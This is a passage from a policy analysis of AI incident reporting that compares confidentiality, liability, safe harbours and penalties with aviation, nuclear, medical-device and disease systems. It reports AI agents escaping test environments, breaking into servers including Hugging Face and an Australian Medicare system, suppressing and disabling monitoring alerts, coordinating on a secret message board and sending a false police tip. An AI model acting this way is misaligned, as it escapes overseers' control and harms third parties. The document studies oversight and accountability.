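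The framework from Kolt and colleagues has some problems when applied to the events of 2026. It separates safety information from commercial information, but when a training method causes a failure, details of that method are both. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap. They also accept that readers may guess an anonymous company's identity. Last August, everyone would have recognised the company behind an unsigned account of 1,200 agents meeting on a secret message board. The framework gives no role to affected parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would receive a report only if it took part as a developer. It also lets a developer choose which parts of a government to tell, but has no rule on what those parts may then tell other governments.

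Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would have developers report to a single national agency. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It would then have 24 hours to tell the agency about any event that weakened a claim in that argument. To investigate, the agency could use the model, its internal workings and complete logs. It could also order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

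With the last power, the agency can spread a lesson without publishing the incident. In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a new trick to get past a model's safeguards and attack an electricity company. The agency turns the trick into tests that every developer must run before release, so competitors learn what to defend against without needing to know whose model failed.

An agency with this much access would hold far more sensitive material than any current recipient of incident reports, yet the proposal sets no rules for confidentiality or onward sharing. It also gives other governments no defined role, though an attack on one country's grid may well concern its neighbours. The regime covers only public models, so it would have missed a break-in carried out solely by an unreleased one. Ortega notes that developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests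 that the agency review each case before release.

### Sharing between companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information in confidence, under a voluntary agreement they signed through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to attack or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. For example, before Anthropic published several ways of getting past models' safeguards, the Forum arranged advance notice for researchers at the other companies.

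Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as testing models and planning for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum also built in legal protections, because competitors who exchange information can breach antitrust law. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and had improved their models as a result. This is the members' own assessment, which outsiders cannot check.

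An agent that escaped from a test would probably fall under dangerous capabilities, which include model autonomy, but a false police tip from a small model probably would not. As of May 2026, the arrangement did not include governments or non-members such as xAI, but the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and was exploring channels to governments.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would require companies to report because they took part in such exchanges, since companies would then share less. This concern is reasonable for a loose early warning but less convincing for an actual incident, where the developer already knows about the event and its reporting deadline is running whether or not it tells its rivals. The case is harder when one member learns from another that its own agent attacked a server. Under the EU's Code, that member's deadline would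 start when it was told. It should, because otherwise six competitors could know about a serious incident while the AI Office did not.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a dedicated organisation to coordinate information sharing, modelled on the centres that do this in other industries. It recommends that researchers develop methods for removing identifying details from reports, as well as rules covering antitrust, liability and contracts. The organisation could admit smaller developers and work with governments, but each new member would make secrets harder to keep.

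### Does secrecy protect companies from scrutiny?

Confidentiality can hide incompetence as easily as it can hide trade secrets. If a confidential report to a regulator had been the only record of the German wiki takeover, the public might never have learned of it or been able to judge whether the regulator acted. California has the same problem on a larger scale, because outsiders cannot tell whether companies are complying with SB 53.

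Leaving the choice to companies does not solve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 25% for its commitments to share information with other companies and governments. In the framework, xAI wrote that it "may redact" its publications and "may" give government agencies unredacted versions, without committing to either. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents together on 16 September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This was better than disclosing none, but outsiders could not tell how many others the company had left out.

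A common proposal is to give the public a summary and regulators the details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends this for information on how companies govern the models they use internally, with the sensitive parts going to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Illinois will partly do this from 2028. Private auditors will see unredacted versions of what developers publish, though a developer can forbid them to take notes or make copies. The public and state officials will get a redacted audit report. Officials are not entitled to the full version, so a private auditor may see more than the government does.

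The states' yearly anonymised summaries are a weaker answer. If California receives only two reports in a year, its summary may be too vague to be useful unless it includes details that could identify both companies. The summary could also appear more than a year after the first event it covers.

Delayed publication of individual reports would serve the public better. A law could require the developer to publish each incident report 90 days after filing it, with the redactions that the states already allow in safety frameworks. The regulator could extend the period if a flaw remained unrepaired. The developer would have to justify every redaction, and the regulator could check the justification against the original report. Most technical secrets would stay protected, since a useful account of the Medicare breach needs the dates, the agent's task, the data it reached and the reason nobody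 stopped it, but not the model's architecture. Companies' reputations would still suffer somewhat, and they might report less as a result.

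## What makes developers report, and what keeps them silent?

Developers have reasons to report less than they know, even when reports stay confidential. A report harms the developer's reputation and exposes it to legal risk, while most of the benefits go to others. A regulator that receives no report often cannot tell whether anything happened. Governments can make reporting safer, make staying silent riskier, or get the same facts from someone else.

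### The developer's calculation

Suppose an engineer finds in old logs that an AI agent broke into a foreign agency's website two months ago. If the company reports it, the agency can repair the site, other agencies can check theirs, and rival developers can test their own agents for the same behaviour. But the company can expect bad press, questions from investors and perhaps a lawsuit. If it stays silent, the agency can't tell from the lack of a report that anything happened.

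In a simple model, reporting is cheaper than silence when:

**R < p × S**

Reporting pays for a developer when p × S is greater than R. R is the cost of reporting minus any benefit, S is the cost, including any penalty, if the developer keeps quiet and the event comes out, and p is the chance that it does. If R is $20 million and S is $60 million (both invented figures), reporting pays only if p is above one in three. If R stays the same and p is one in twenty, S would have to exceed $400 million.

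In the Medicare case, p was probably close to zero, because Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI reported it anyway, so fear of discovery cannot be the only motive. Staff may think a warning is right, and a company that expects to deal with a government for years may want its trust. But a regulator that relies on these motives will get most of its reports from companies that have them.

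Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI came under scrutiny soon after its July announcement. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August, two weeks after the announcement, 15 state attorneys general had directed the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. Alabama had opened its own investigation by 26 August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made bad publicity especially damaging.

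### Did California use OpenAI's disclosures against it?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count misleading statements or affected users instead. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the penalties.

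OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret, because Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. Without OpenAI's announcement, though, the public might have taken longer to learn whose agents were responsible. Other parts of California's case against OpenAI come from the company's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without OpenAI's help. Bonta also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

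The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also relies on what OpenAI told state investigators. It alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It gave the higher figure during an investigation, so this part of the complaint does not penalise voluntary reporting.

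Bonta also criticises OpenAI for withholding information. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents supports his claim that OpenAI misled the public. Fuller disclosure would have weakened that claim, but it would also have given him more than 50 further incidents to cite. A lawyer at another developer could therefore cite the suit in favour of either full disclosure or none.

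No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

Four nonprofit groups had filed a broader lawsuit on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to paywalled vote count data from Georgia, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed 34 days earlier. Anthropic published its own findings, while Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked, yet both are being sued.

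### The aviation safe harbour

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA started the programme in 1975, after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that parts of the aviation system were not sharing information with each other.

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports and not to use them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

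The reporter also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
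- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

By the early 2020s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. Part of the reason is that pilots often file to qualify for a waiver of penalties, as the pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA ASRS Reports*. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

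OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so under the same 10-day rule it would have had until 22 August at the latest to report it. Its email of 10 September would have arrived 19 days too late to earn a waiver. The rule is useful for AI because it rewards fast reporting and also counts the 10 days from when the reporter should have known, so a company could not gain time by failing to look.

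The comparison with aviation is imperfect because the waiver protects individuals, whereas a frontier developer is a company with lawyers and shareholders. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while a developer is seldom harmed by its own agent. A closer equivalent would let engineers and testers send confidential reports to a body that cannot punish anyone, such as an AI testing institute. The aviation system also leaves existing mandatory reporting in place, so an AI version would not have to replace the reporting duties in the EU or the US states.

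### The 2015 Act and the November advice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets US companies share cyber threat indicators, such as technical traces of an attack, with each other and with the federal government. It also protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. The act currently expires on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

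A company considering whether to share information under the US cyber threat-sharing law cannot be sure that the law's protections will last. The law has already lapsed several times in two years, and a House bill of 8 December to fund the government until 19 March would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), but Senator Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

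Even while the Act is in force, it helps the victim of an AI agent more than the agent's developer. The Act would protect Hugging Face if the company told other platforms how the agents got in. OpenAI could share the same technical details, but it would remain liable for the attack itself. The false police tip would probably fall outside the Act because it involved no threat to a computer network.

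On 12 November, officials from the White House's Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They said existing standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might discourage them from sharing important information, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). A month earlier, the same task force had demanded immediate disclosure and warned of unspecified consequences.

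It is unclear who would benefit from the advice. Eastland cites an unnamed official who described it as an incentive for AI companies. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters report, describes a discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but mentions no new rule or legal protection. Developers do not know which agencies will follow the advice, or whether it covers attacks by their own AI agents.

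The advice also cannot stop a state or a private group from suing. The nonprofits filed their case on the day of the meeting, and California filed four days later.

### Does immunity reward carelessness?

If a developer can avoid any penalty by filing a report, it has less reason to pay for a secure test environment. It could keep testing in one it knows is faulty and report each escape afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related argument about a proposed framework for frontier AI. It argues that developers' other obligations would get their force from liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

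Unlike blanket immunity, a safe harbour can protect the act of reporting without excusing the conduct. The regulator would promise not to use the report as evidence, but could still penalise the developer using logs, witnesses or complaints from victims.

It is hard to decide how to treat evidence that the regulator finds only because of the report. The aviation rule also bars the use of information derived from a report. If Australia had the same rule, it could hardly penalise OpenAI for the Medicare breach, because it first learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. Without such a rule, a report would lead investigators straight to the logs, and the protection would be worth little.

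A reasonable compromise would reduce penalties for inadvertent behaviour that developers report promptly, keep full liability for developers that ignored warnings, and leave victims free to sue. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Under this compromise, OpenAI's liability would depend heavily on whether it ignored the signs or missed them, and the state would need internal records to prove which.

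In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed liability safe harbours to overcome developers' fear of legal exposure. For a voluntary version of their system, they also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. This would give developers a financial reason to keep reporting, but someone would still have to notice when a company left an incident out.

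A safe harbour in one country does not bind the courts of another. If a US agency promised not to penalise the developer in the invented Belgian hospital case, the injured patient could still sue in Belgium and the AI Office could still seek a fine. A developer whose agents may have affected several countries will probably write its report with the least protective country in mind.

### Penalties for silence

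A penalty makes silence more expensive, but the developer discounts it by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in twenty, California's maximum of $1 million adds $50,000 to the expected cost of silence. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. At the same odds, that adds $45 million, more than the $20 million cost of reporting in the earlier example. But the AI Office is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first missed report, so the real deterrent is weaker.

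A legal duty can make a company report events it would prefer to keep quiet. Managers have to decide whether each event qualifies, and a knowingly false answer can be an offence. But a company cannot report events that nobody has found, and a badly drafted duty discourages people from looking. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only when a company does a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing a superficial one or none at all. Deadlines that start at discovery create a similar incentive to leave old logs unread.

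Developers cannot report behaviour they have not detected, and outside testers have found gaps in one laboratory's internal monitoring of its agents. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, according to Fortune (2026). The proposal suits OpenAI, which was already expanding its monitoring, because competitors would have to pay for monitoring too. It is still sensible, because a duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to benefit from not knowing about such incidents.

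### Employees, auditors and victims

Other people can raise the chance of discovery, and each of them knows things that a developer might leave out.

An employee can reveal that a company knew about an event and decided not to report it. OpenAI officials kept the German wiki takeover quiet for weeks, and a protected employee could have told an authority then. California's SB 53 would have given that employee little help. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they disclose a danger arising from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The wiki takeover probably involved neither. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but an employee may not know whether an unreported incident is a breach when lawyers disagree about it.

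An auditor who compared OpenAI's logs with its list of reported incidents might have found the gap between the 27 public incidents and the 80 or more the company later acknowledged. But auditors usually examine only samples, and they may hesitate to offend a company that pays them.

Outsiders without internal access can check only what a company publishes. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 and the company's own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such groups can be useful where a developer has made specific public promises, but they cannot find an undisclosed incident in its internal logs.

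Victims can report damage that the developer cannot see. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. According to California's complaint, OpenAI said it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

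Victims do not always notice a break-in, and those who do may fear bad publicity as much as the developer does. Ordinary users are often better able to report failures that involve no break-in, such as dangerous medical advice. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) therefore recommends collecting reports from downstream users as well as developers.

### The 2024 case for combining channels

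Dixon and Frase argued in March 2024 that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting each had limits when used alone. At the time, the United States had no significant legislative initiative on AI incident reporting. Two public databases tried to cover all kinds of AI harm, and both relied on people submitting media reports. The AI Incident Database had 2,813 reports about 547 incidents by September 2023, and the AIAAIC Repository had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. The two classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily compare them.

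Other industries had similar problems. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. In cybersecurity, the government was replacing voluntary standards with mandatory reporting in selected areas. Dixon and Frase proposed three reporting channels with common minimum requirements. Organisations would have to report specified incidents, individuals and groups could volunteer others, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report what they saw.

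The events of 2026 support the proposal, since victims, journalists and developers each uncovered some of them. A database of media reports could not have included the Medicare breach in August because no journalist knew about it.

### Investigating incidents and checking repairs

A report from any of these channels may still leave the cause unclear. In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack was valuable, but it was short and depended on OpenAI's permission. An investigator with legal powers could decide which questions to ask. Arnold and Llerena suggest several, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the task placed on the models, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents. Dixon and Frase had already proposed a permanent body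 for this work, inspired by the boards that investigate transport accidents.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible for it. When Transluce noticed attempts to hack an Education Department website, it could say only that the agents were apparently OpenAI's. Agents could present a verifiable identifier whenever they contact a website, but an escaped agent might remove it, so developers would also need network records that their agents cannot alter. Better tracing would make early reporting more attractive, because a developer would expect the victim to find out anyway.

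GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve for investigators. The 15 attorneys general instructed one company to preserve data about one incident, after the attack had happened. A general rule would apply before anyone knew which logs would matter. It would have to limit how long developers keep data and protect personal information, since OpenAI's search for past incidents alone covered about 50 petabytes.

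GovAI proposes pilot schemes for safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot is wiser than a permanent immunity law because nobody yet knows how developers would respond. But it would be hard to evaluate, since only a handful of developers could take part, and an increase in reports might mean either that they were more open or that their agents were behaving worse. The time between discovering a problem and reporting it might be a better measure, if investigators could check the discovery date against the logs.

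GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, regulators to check that developers carry out those plans, and the whole industry to learn from the failures. If Anthropic had reported the May visa application immediately, a regulator could have checked by June whether the company had blocked its test agents from the live site.

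## How do other industries share incident reports across borders?

Governments have long exchanged reports about aircraft accidents, nuclear accidents, faulty medical devices and disease outbreaks. In all four fields, national authorities send the reports to one another or to an international body, so a warning can cross a border through these systems only after one of those authorities knows about the event.

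| System | What qualifies | Who tells whom | First notice | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Accidents, serious incidents, and other incidents that a country will investigate | The country where it happened tells the other countries involved | "With a minimum of delay" | Treaty, with detailed standards in an annex |
| Nuclear power | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | The country responsible for the facility tells affected countries and the nuclear agency | "Forthwith" | Treaty |
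| Medical devices | Serious public health threats and worrying trends | One regulator tells the others | No fixed deadline | Guidance for participating regulators |
| Infectious disease | Events that may become an international emergency | A government tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours after assessing the event | Binding regulations, but countries can reject amendments |

### Civil aviation

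The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on international air travel. Its Article 26 requires a country to hold an inquiry if a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory, according to *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. The detailed rules are in Annex 13 to the convention, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

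Under Annex 13, an aviation accident involves a death, a serious injury, major structural damage or a missing aircraft. The annex defines serious injury precisely enough that two investigators would usually agree on whether an injury qualifies. The definition includes any injury that needs more than 48 hours in hospital, and any fracture except simple ones of the fingers, toes or nose. A serious incident is a near miss with a high probability of an accident, and differs from an accident "only in the result". Annex 13 dates from 1951, but its rules on notifying and investigating serious incidents were not added until 1994.

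Suppose a Japanese airline's jet, designed in the United States and assembled in Canada, crashes in Australia. Australia must notify the other three countries and ICAO. It can do so by telephone or email, and must not delay the notice because some details are missing. If Australia is unaware of a serious incident, Japan must notify Australia, the United States and Canada.

Australia leads the investigation, but each of the other three countries can appoint a representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and take part in discussions of the findings. For accidents that attract unusual public attention, ICAO recommends publishing a preliminary report within 30 days.

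Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Any proceedings about blame must be separate. Investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. This protection is narrower than the immunity in the voluntary US scheme that NASA runs, because courts and regulators can still act on evidence they gather themselves.

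Annex 13 sets rules but does not measure how well countries follow them. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, provides some evidence that the approach works. Wei and Heim report that its lack of regulatory power, its independence from politics and its openness to outside experts have made companies more willing to take part, partly because participants get access to information about the accident.

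### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry has separate systems for warning other countries, describing how serious an event was, and learning from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, has a role in all three.

#### The emergency notice

Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The convention covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, and accidents in some uses of radioactive material in medicine, industry and space, but its list does not include nuclear weapons. Governments may voluntarily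 report accidents it doesn't cover.

In its first notice, the country states what happened, when and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures, and add to this as the emergency develops. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. AI developers had no such list in September 2026, when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for more than a day.

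The convention binds the countries that join it, but it sets no fines. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, although a country can opt out of both when it joins. A country can also leave the convention with a year's notice.

#### The severity scale

After Chernobyl, people in different countries received different information about nuclear events, according to IAEA slides. France and Japan were among the countries that developed their own severity scales. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency produced a common one, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES).

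INES has seven levels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the European Nuclear Society. The rating depends on how an event affected people and the environment, the barriers that contain radiation, and "defence in depth", the layers of protection against an accident. An event that hurt nobody can therefore get a rating if a safety measure failed.

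Countries voluntarily use INES, a scale for rating nuclear and radiological events, to inform the public. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that the scale is not a notification system for emergencies, so countries should not wait for a rating before warning their neighbours. The United States sends the IAEA its ratings for events at level 2 or above, and for any others that attract international interest.

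An accident's severity rating can change a great deal depending on whether related events are rated separately or together. According to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*, the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan was first rated 5, then 7 once the events at three reactors were combined into one. Those two levels represent a roughly hundredfold difference in severity. An AI scale would have the same problem whenever several test runs shared a cause.

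#### The system for learning

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience is a confidential exchange that the IAEA runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency. The IAEA says that each participating country names authorised users, who submit reports and pass on the lessons at home. The users also meet regularly to discuss events. The IAEA has separate systems for fuel plants and research reactors.

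Countries filed 246 reports on nuclear plants from 2015 to 2017, or about 82 a year, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*. This shows that governments use the system, but not that it made plants safer. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* notes that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to their number of plants, because of organisational problems at home. A country that files many reports may therefore be better at reporting, rather than have more incidents.

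### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers, like AI developers, sell the same product in many countries, so a fault that appears in one hospital probably exists in others. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) runs an exchange through which regulators can warn each other before a recall. The participants are the European Commission and regulators from 26 countries, including China and the United States.

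IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025) says when a regulator should send a report. An event qualifies if it points to an unanticipated public health threat and either caused a death or serious injury or could cause one if it happened again. Regulators can also report a trend, such as an unusually high rate of repeat operations on one type of hip implant, or ask whether others have seen the same problem. A single incident normally doesn't qualify unless it has clear implications for public health.

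In one of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer finds that its HIV test can give false negative results that the device's own checks do not catch. The test is used worldwide, in some places to screen donated blood. A regulator that learns of this would send the others a standard form describing the device, the problem and any action taken so far. The form has a field for the software version, so a regulator could use it to report a faulty AI system inside a medical device.

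The exchange has no fixed deadline for a first report, but a regulator that asks for help can set a date for replies. The regulator can also ask the manufacturer to comment on a draft's accuracy. This may prevent technical mistakes, although a long consultation would delay the warning.

The regulator that writes the report decides whether it is confidential. An open report goes to every participant, whereas a confidential one goes only to regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the sender. Recipients need the sender's permission to publish either kind or to contact the manufacturer about it. The manufacturer can't veto onward sharing. These rules would suit AI reports too, but a country without the right confidentiality arrangement could miss a warning about a product its hospitals use.

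Regulators send their reports by email, and a small secretariat keeps records without assessing the reports. IMDRF's examples have no dates or outcomes, and the secretariat's statistics cover only participation and the number of reports, so neither shows how many injuries the exchange has prevented.

### Infectious disease

The International Health Regulations set the most precise deadline of the four systems. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may become a public health emergency of international concern. It makes this assessment with a standard decision tool in an annex to the regulations. The 2024 amendments keep the 24-hour limit (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024).

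The assessment, rather than the first case, triggers the notice, so a slow assessment delays it, as a slow determination could under New York's AI law. The 2024 amendments partly address this for diseases. A government that does not yet have enough information to complete the assessment "should" now keep WHO informed, where the earlier text used "may".

WHO generally does not share a government's notification with other governments until it declares an international emergency or another listed condition applies. But WHO can act on information from other sources. It must offer to help the government concerned assess the event, and if that government refuses, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Governments therefore have less to gain from staying silent. An AI equivalent would let an international body warn other countries based on a report from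 a victim or an independent researcher, even if the developer's government had said nothing.

The regulations are binding, but WHO can't force a country to comply. The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reports that 11 of the 196 parties rejected the 2024 amendments, so the earlier versions still apply to them. The United States was one of the 11, according to the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries. It adds that some others rejected the amendments mainly to protect their sovereignty over health. For the remaining parties, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 without each country having to ratify them.

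The regulations also depend on each country's health system. The online reference article *International Health Regulations* reports that high-level assessments of the response to past outbreaks pointed to a need for "more joined-up thinking" between strengthening health systems and guarding against outbreaks. A 24-hour limit does little if a country lacks the clinics and laboratories to recognise an outbreak, or if its government expects a warning to damage trade and travel. The regulations therefore require each country to build the capacity to detect and assess events.

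### Which of these foundations does AI have?

Ortega argues that frontier AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people in a short time. He concludes that incident systems in those fields are good templates for AI. His comparison uses US domestic systems and mostly concerns the size of the possible harm. Cross-border reporting also depends on detecting and measuring accidents, which may be much harder in one field than in another even when the accidents are equally severe.

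#### Licensed operators

Airlines and nuclear plants need a licence, so a regulator knows who they are and can stop them operating. The AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require a licence to train a frontier model. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and regulators know which ones, which partly makes up for the lack of licensing. This doesn't help with models that anyone can download, since governments may not know who is running copies.

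#### Accidents that are hard to hide

A crashed airliner leaves wreckage, and neighbouring countries can measure radiation from a nuclear accident. Under the Early Notification Convention, a country with no nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a country that has an active nuclear programme but has not joined the convention.

AI mostly lacks this advantage. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to it. An international body could offer similar help with monitoring by showing countries without frontier developers how to look for AI agents in their server logs. Medical devices are a closer precedent than aircraft, because regulators sometimes discover a fault only by comparing many cases that each looked ordinary.

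#### Agreed measures of severity

There are official definitions of an AI incident, such as the OECD's, but no severity scale that all governments use. INES, the international scale for nuclear events, includes events that harmed nobody. An AI version could do the same, and rate an incident in which an agent left its test environment without harming anyone.

Finding a common unit is the harder problem. Engineers can measure how much radioactive material escaped, but they have no similar way to compare a false police tip with the theft of login details. An AI scale would probably need separate criteria for harm, the access an agent gained, and the number of safeguards that failed. The severity tiers discussed earlier could be a start, but they are too coarse to compare events across countries.

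#### Shared technical standards

Aviation investigators can read a flight recorder wherever the aircraft came down. AI developers each keep their own kinds of logs. Wei and Heim write that researchers have not agreed on how to classify or investigate AI incidents. The OECD's reporting form and other early documentation standards may help, but Wei and Heim expect that getting companies to adopt them could be difficult.

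Companies may also decline to join a reporting system that copies a successful one. The US railway regulator modelled a confidential reporting scheme on aviation's and had NASA run it too, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think participation might be low in AI too, because developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their products cause harm in many industries at once. AI developers also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other schemes.

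### Would speed and national rivalry prevent an agreement?

One argument against an international system is that AI changes too fast for governments to define what countries should report. Aviation's slow rulemaking supports this argument. ICAO adopted its rules on investigating accidents involving remotely piloted aircraft in March 2024, but they did not apply until 26 November 2026, 32 months later. By contrast, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI was already asking the state to amend it in August 2026.

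But aviation limits the problem by keeping the basic duty to investigate in the treaty and the details in an annex, which ICAO has amended 19 times. Governments could similarly agree on contact points, prompt notice and rights to information, and revise the list of reportable AI events more often. They could also define those events by their effects. The Early Notification Convention applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so it covers new reactor designs without a new definition.

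National rivalry is a more serious obstacle. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, and an incident report might reveal what a country's models can do or where its defences are weak. The usual reply is that nuclear technology was just as sensitive in 1986, yet within months of Chernobyl, Cold War rivals agreed to give early notice of nuclear accidents.

This reply shows that rivals can reach an agreement, but the nuclear agreement was fairly narrow. It left out weapons, and governments can warn their neighbours about fallout without disclosing how to build a reactor. Secrets are harder to keep out of AI reports. A weather forecast helps a neighbour protect people and can't be used as a weapon, whereas a description of how an agent broke into a server could help the recipient attack similar servers. A first AI agreement would therefore have a better chance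 if it covered only the less sensitive part of each report and left the method of attack to a separate channel.

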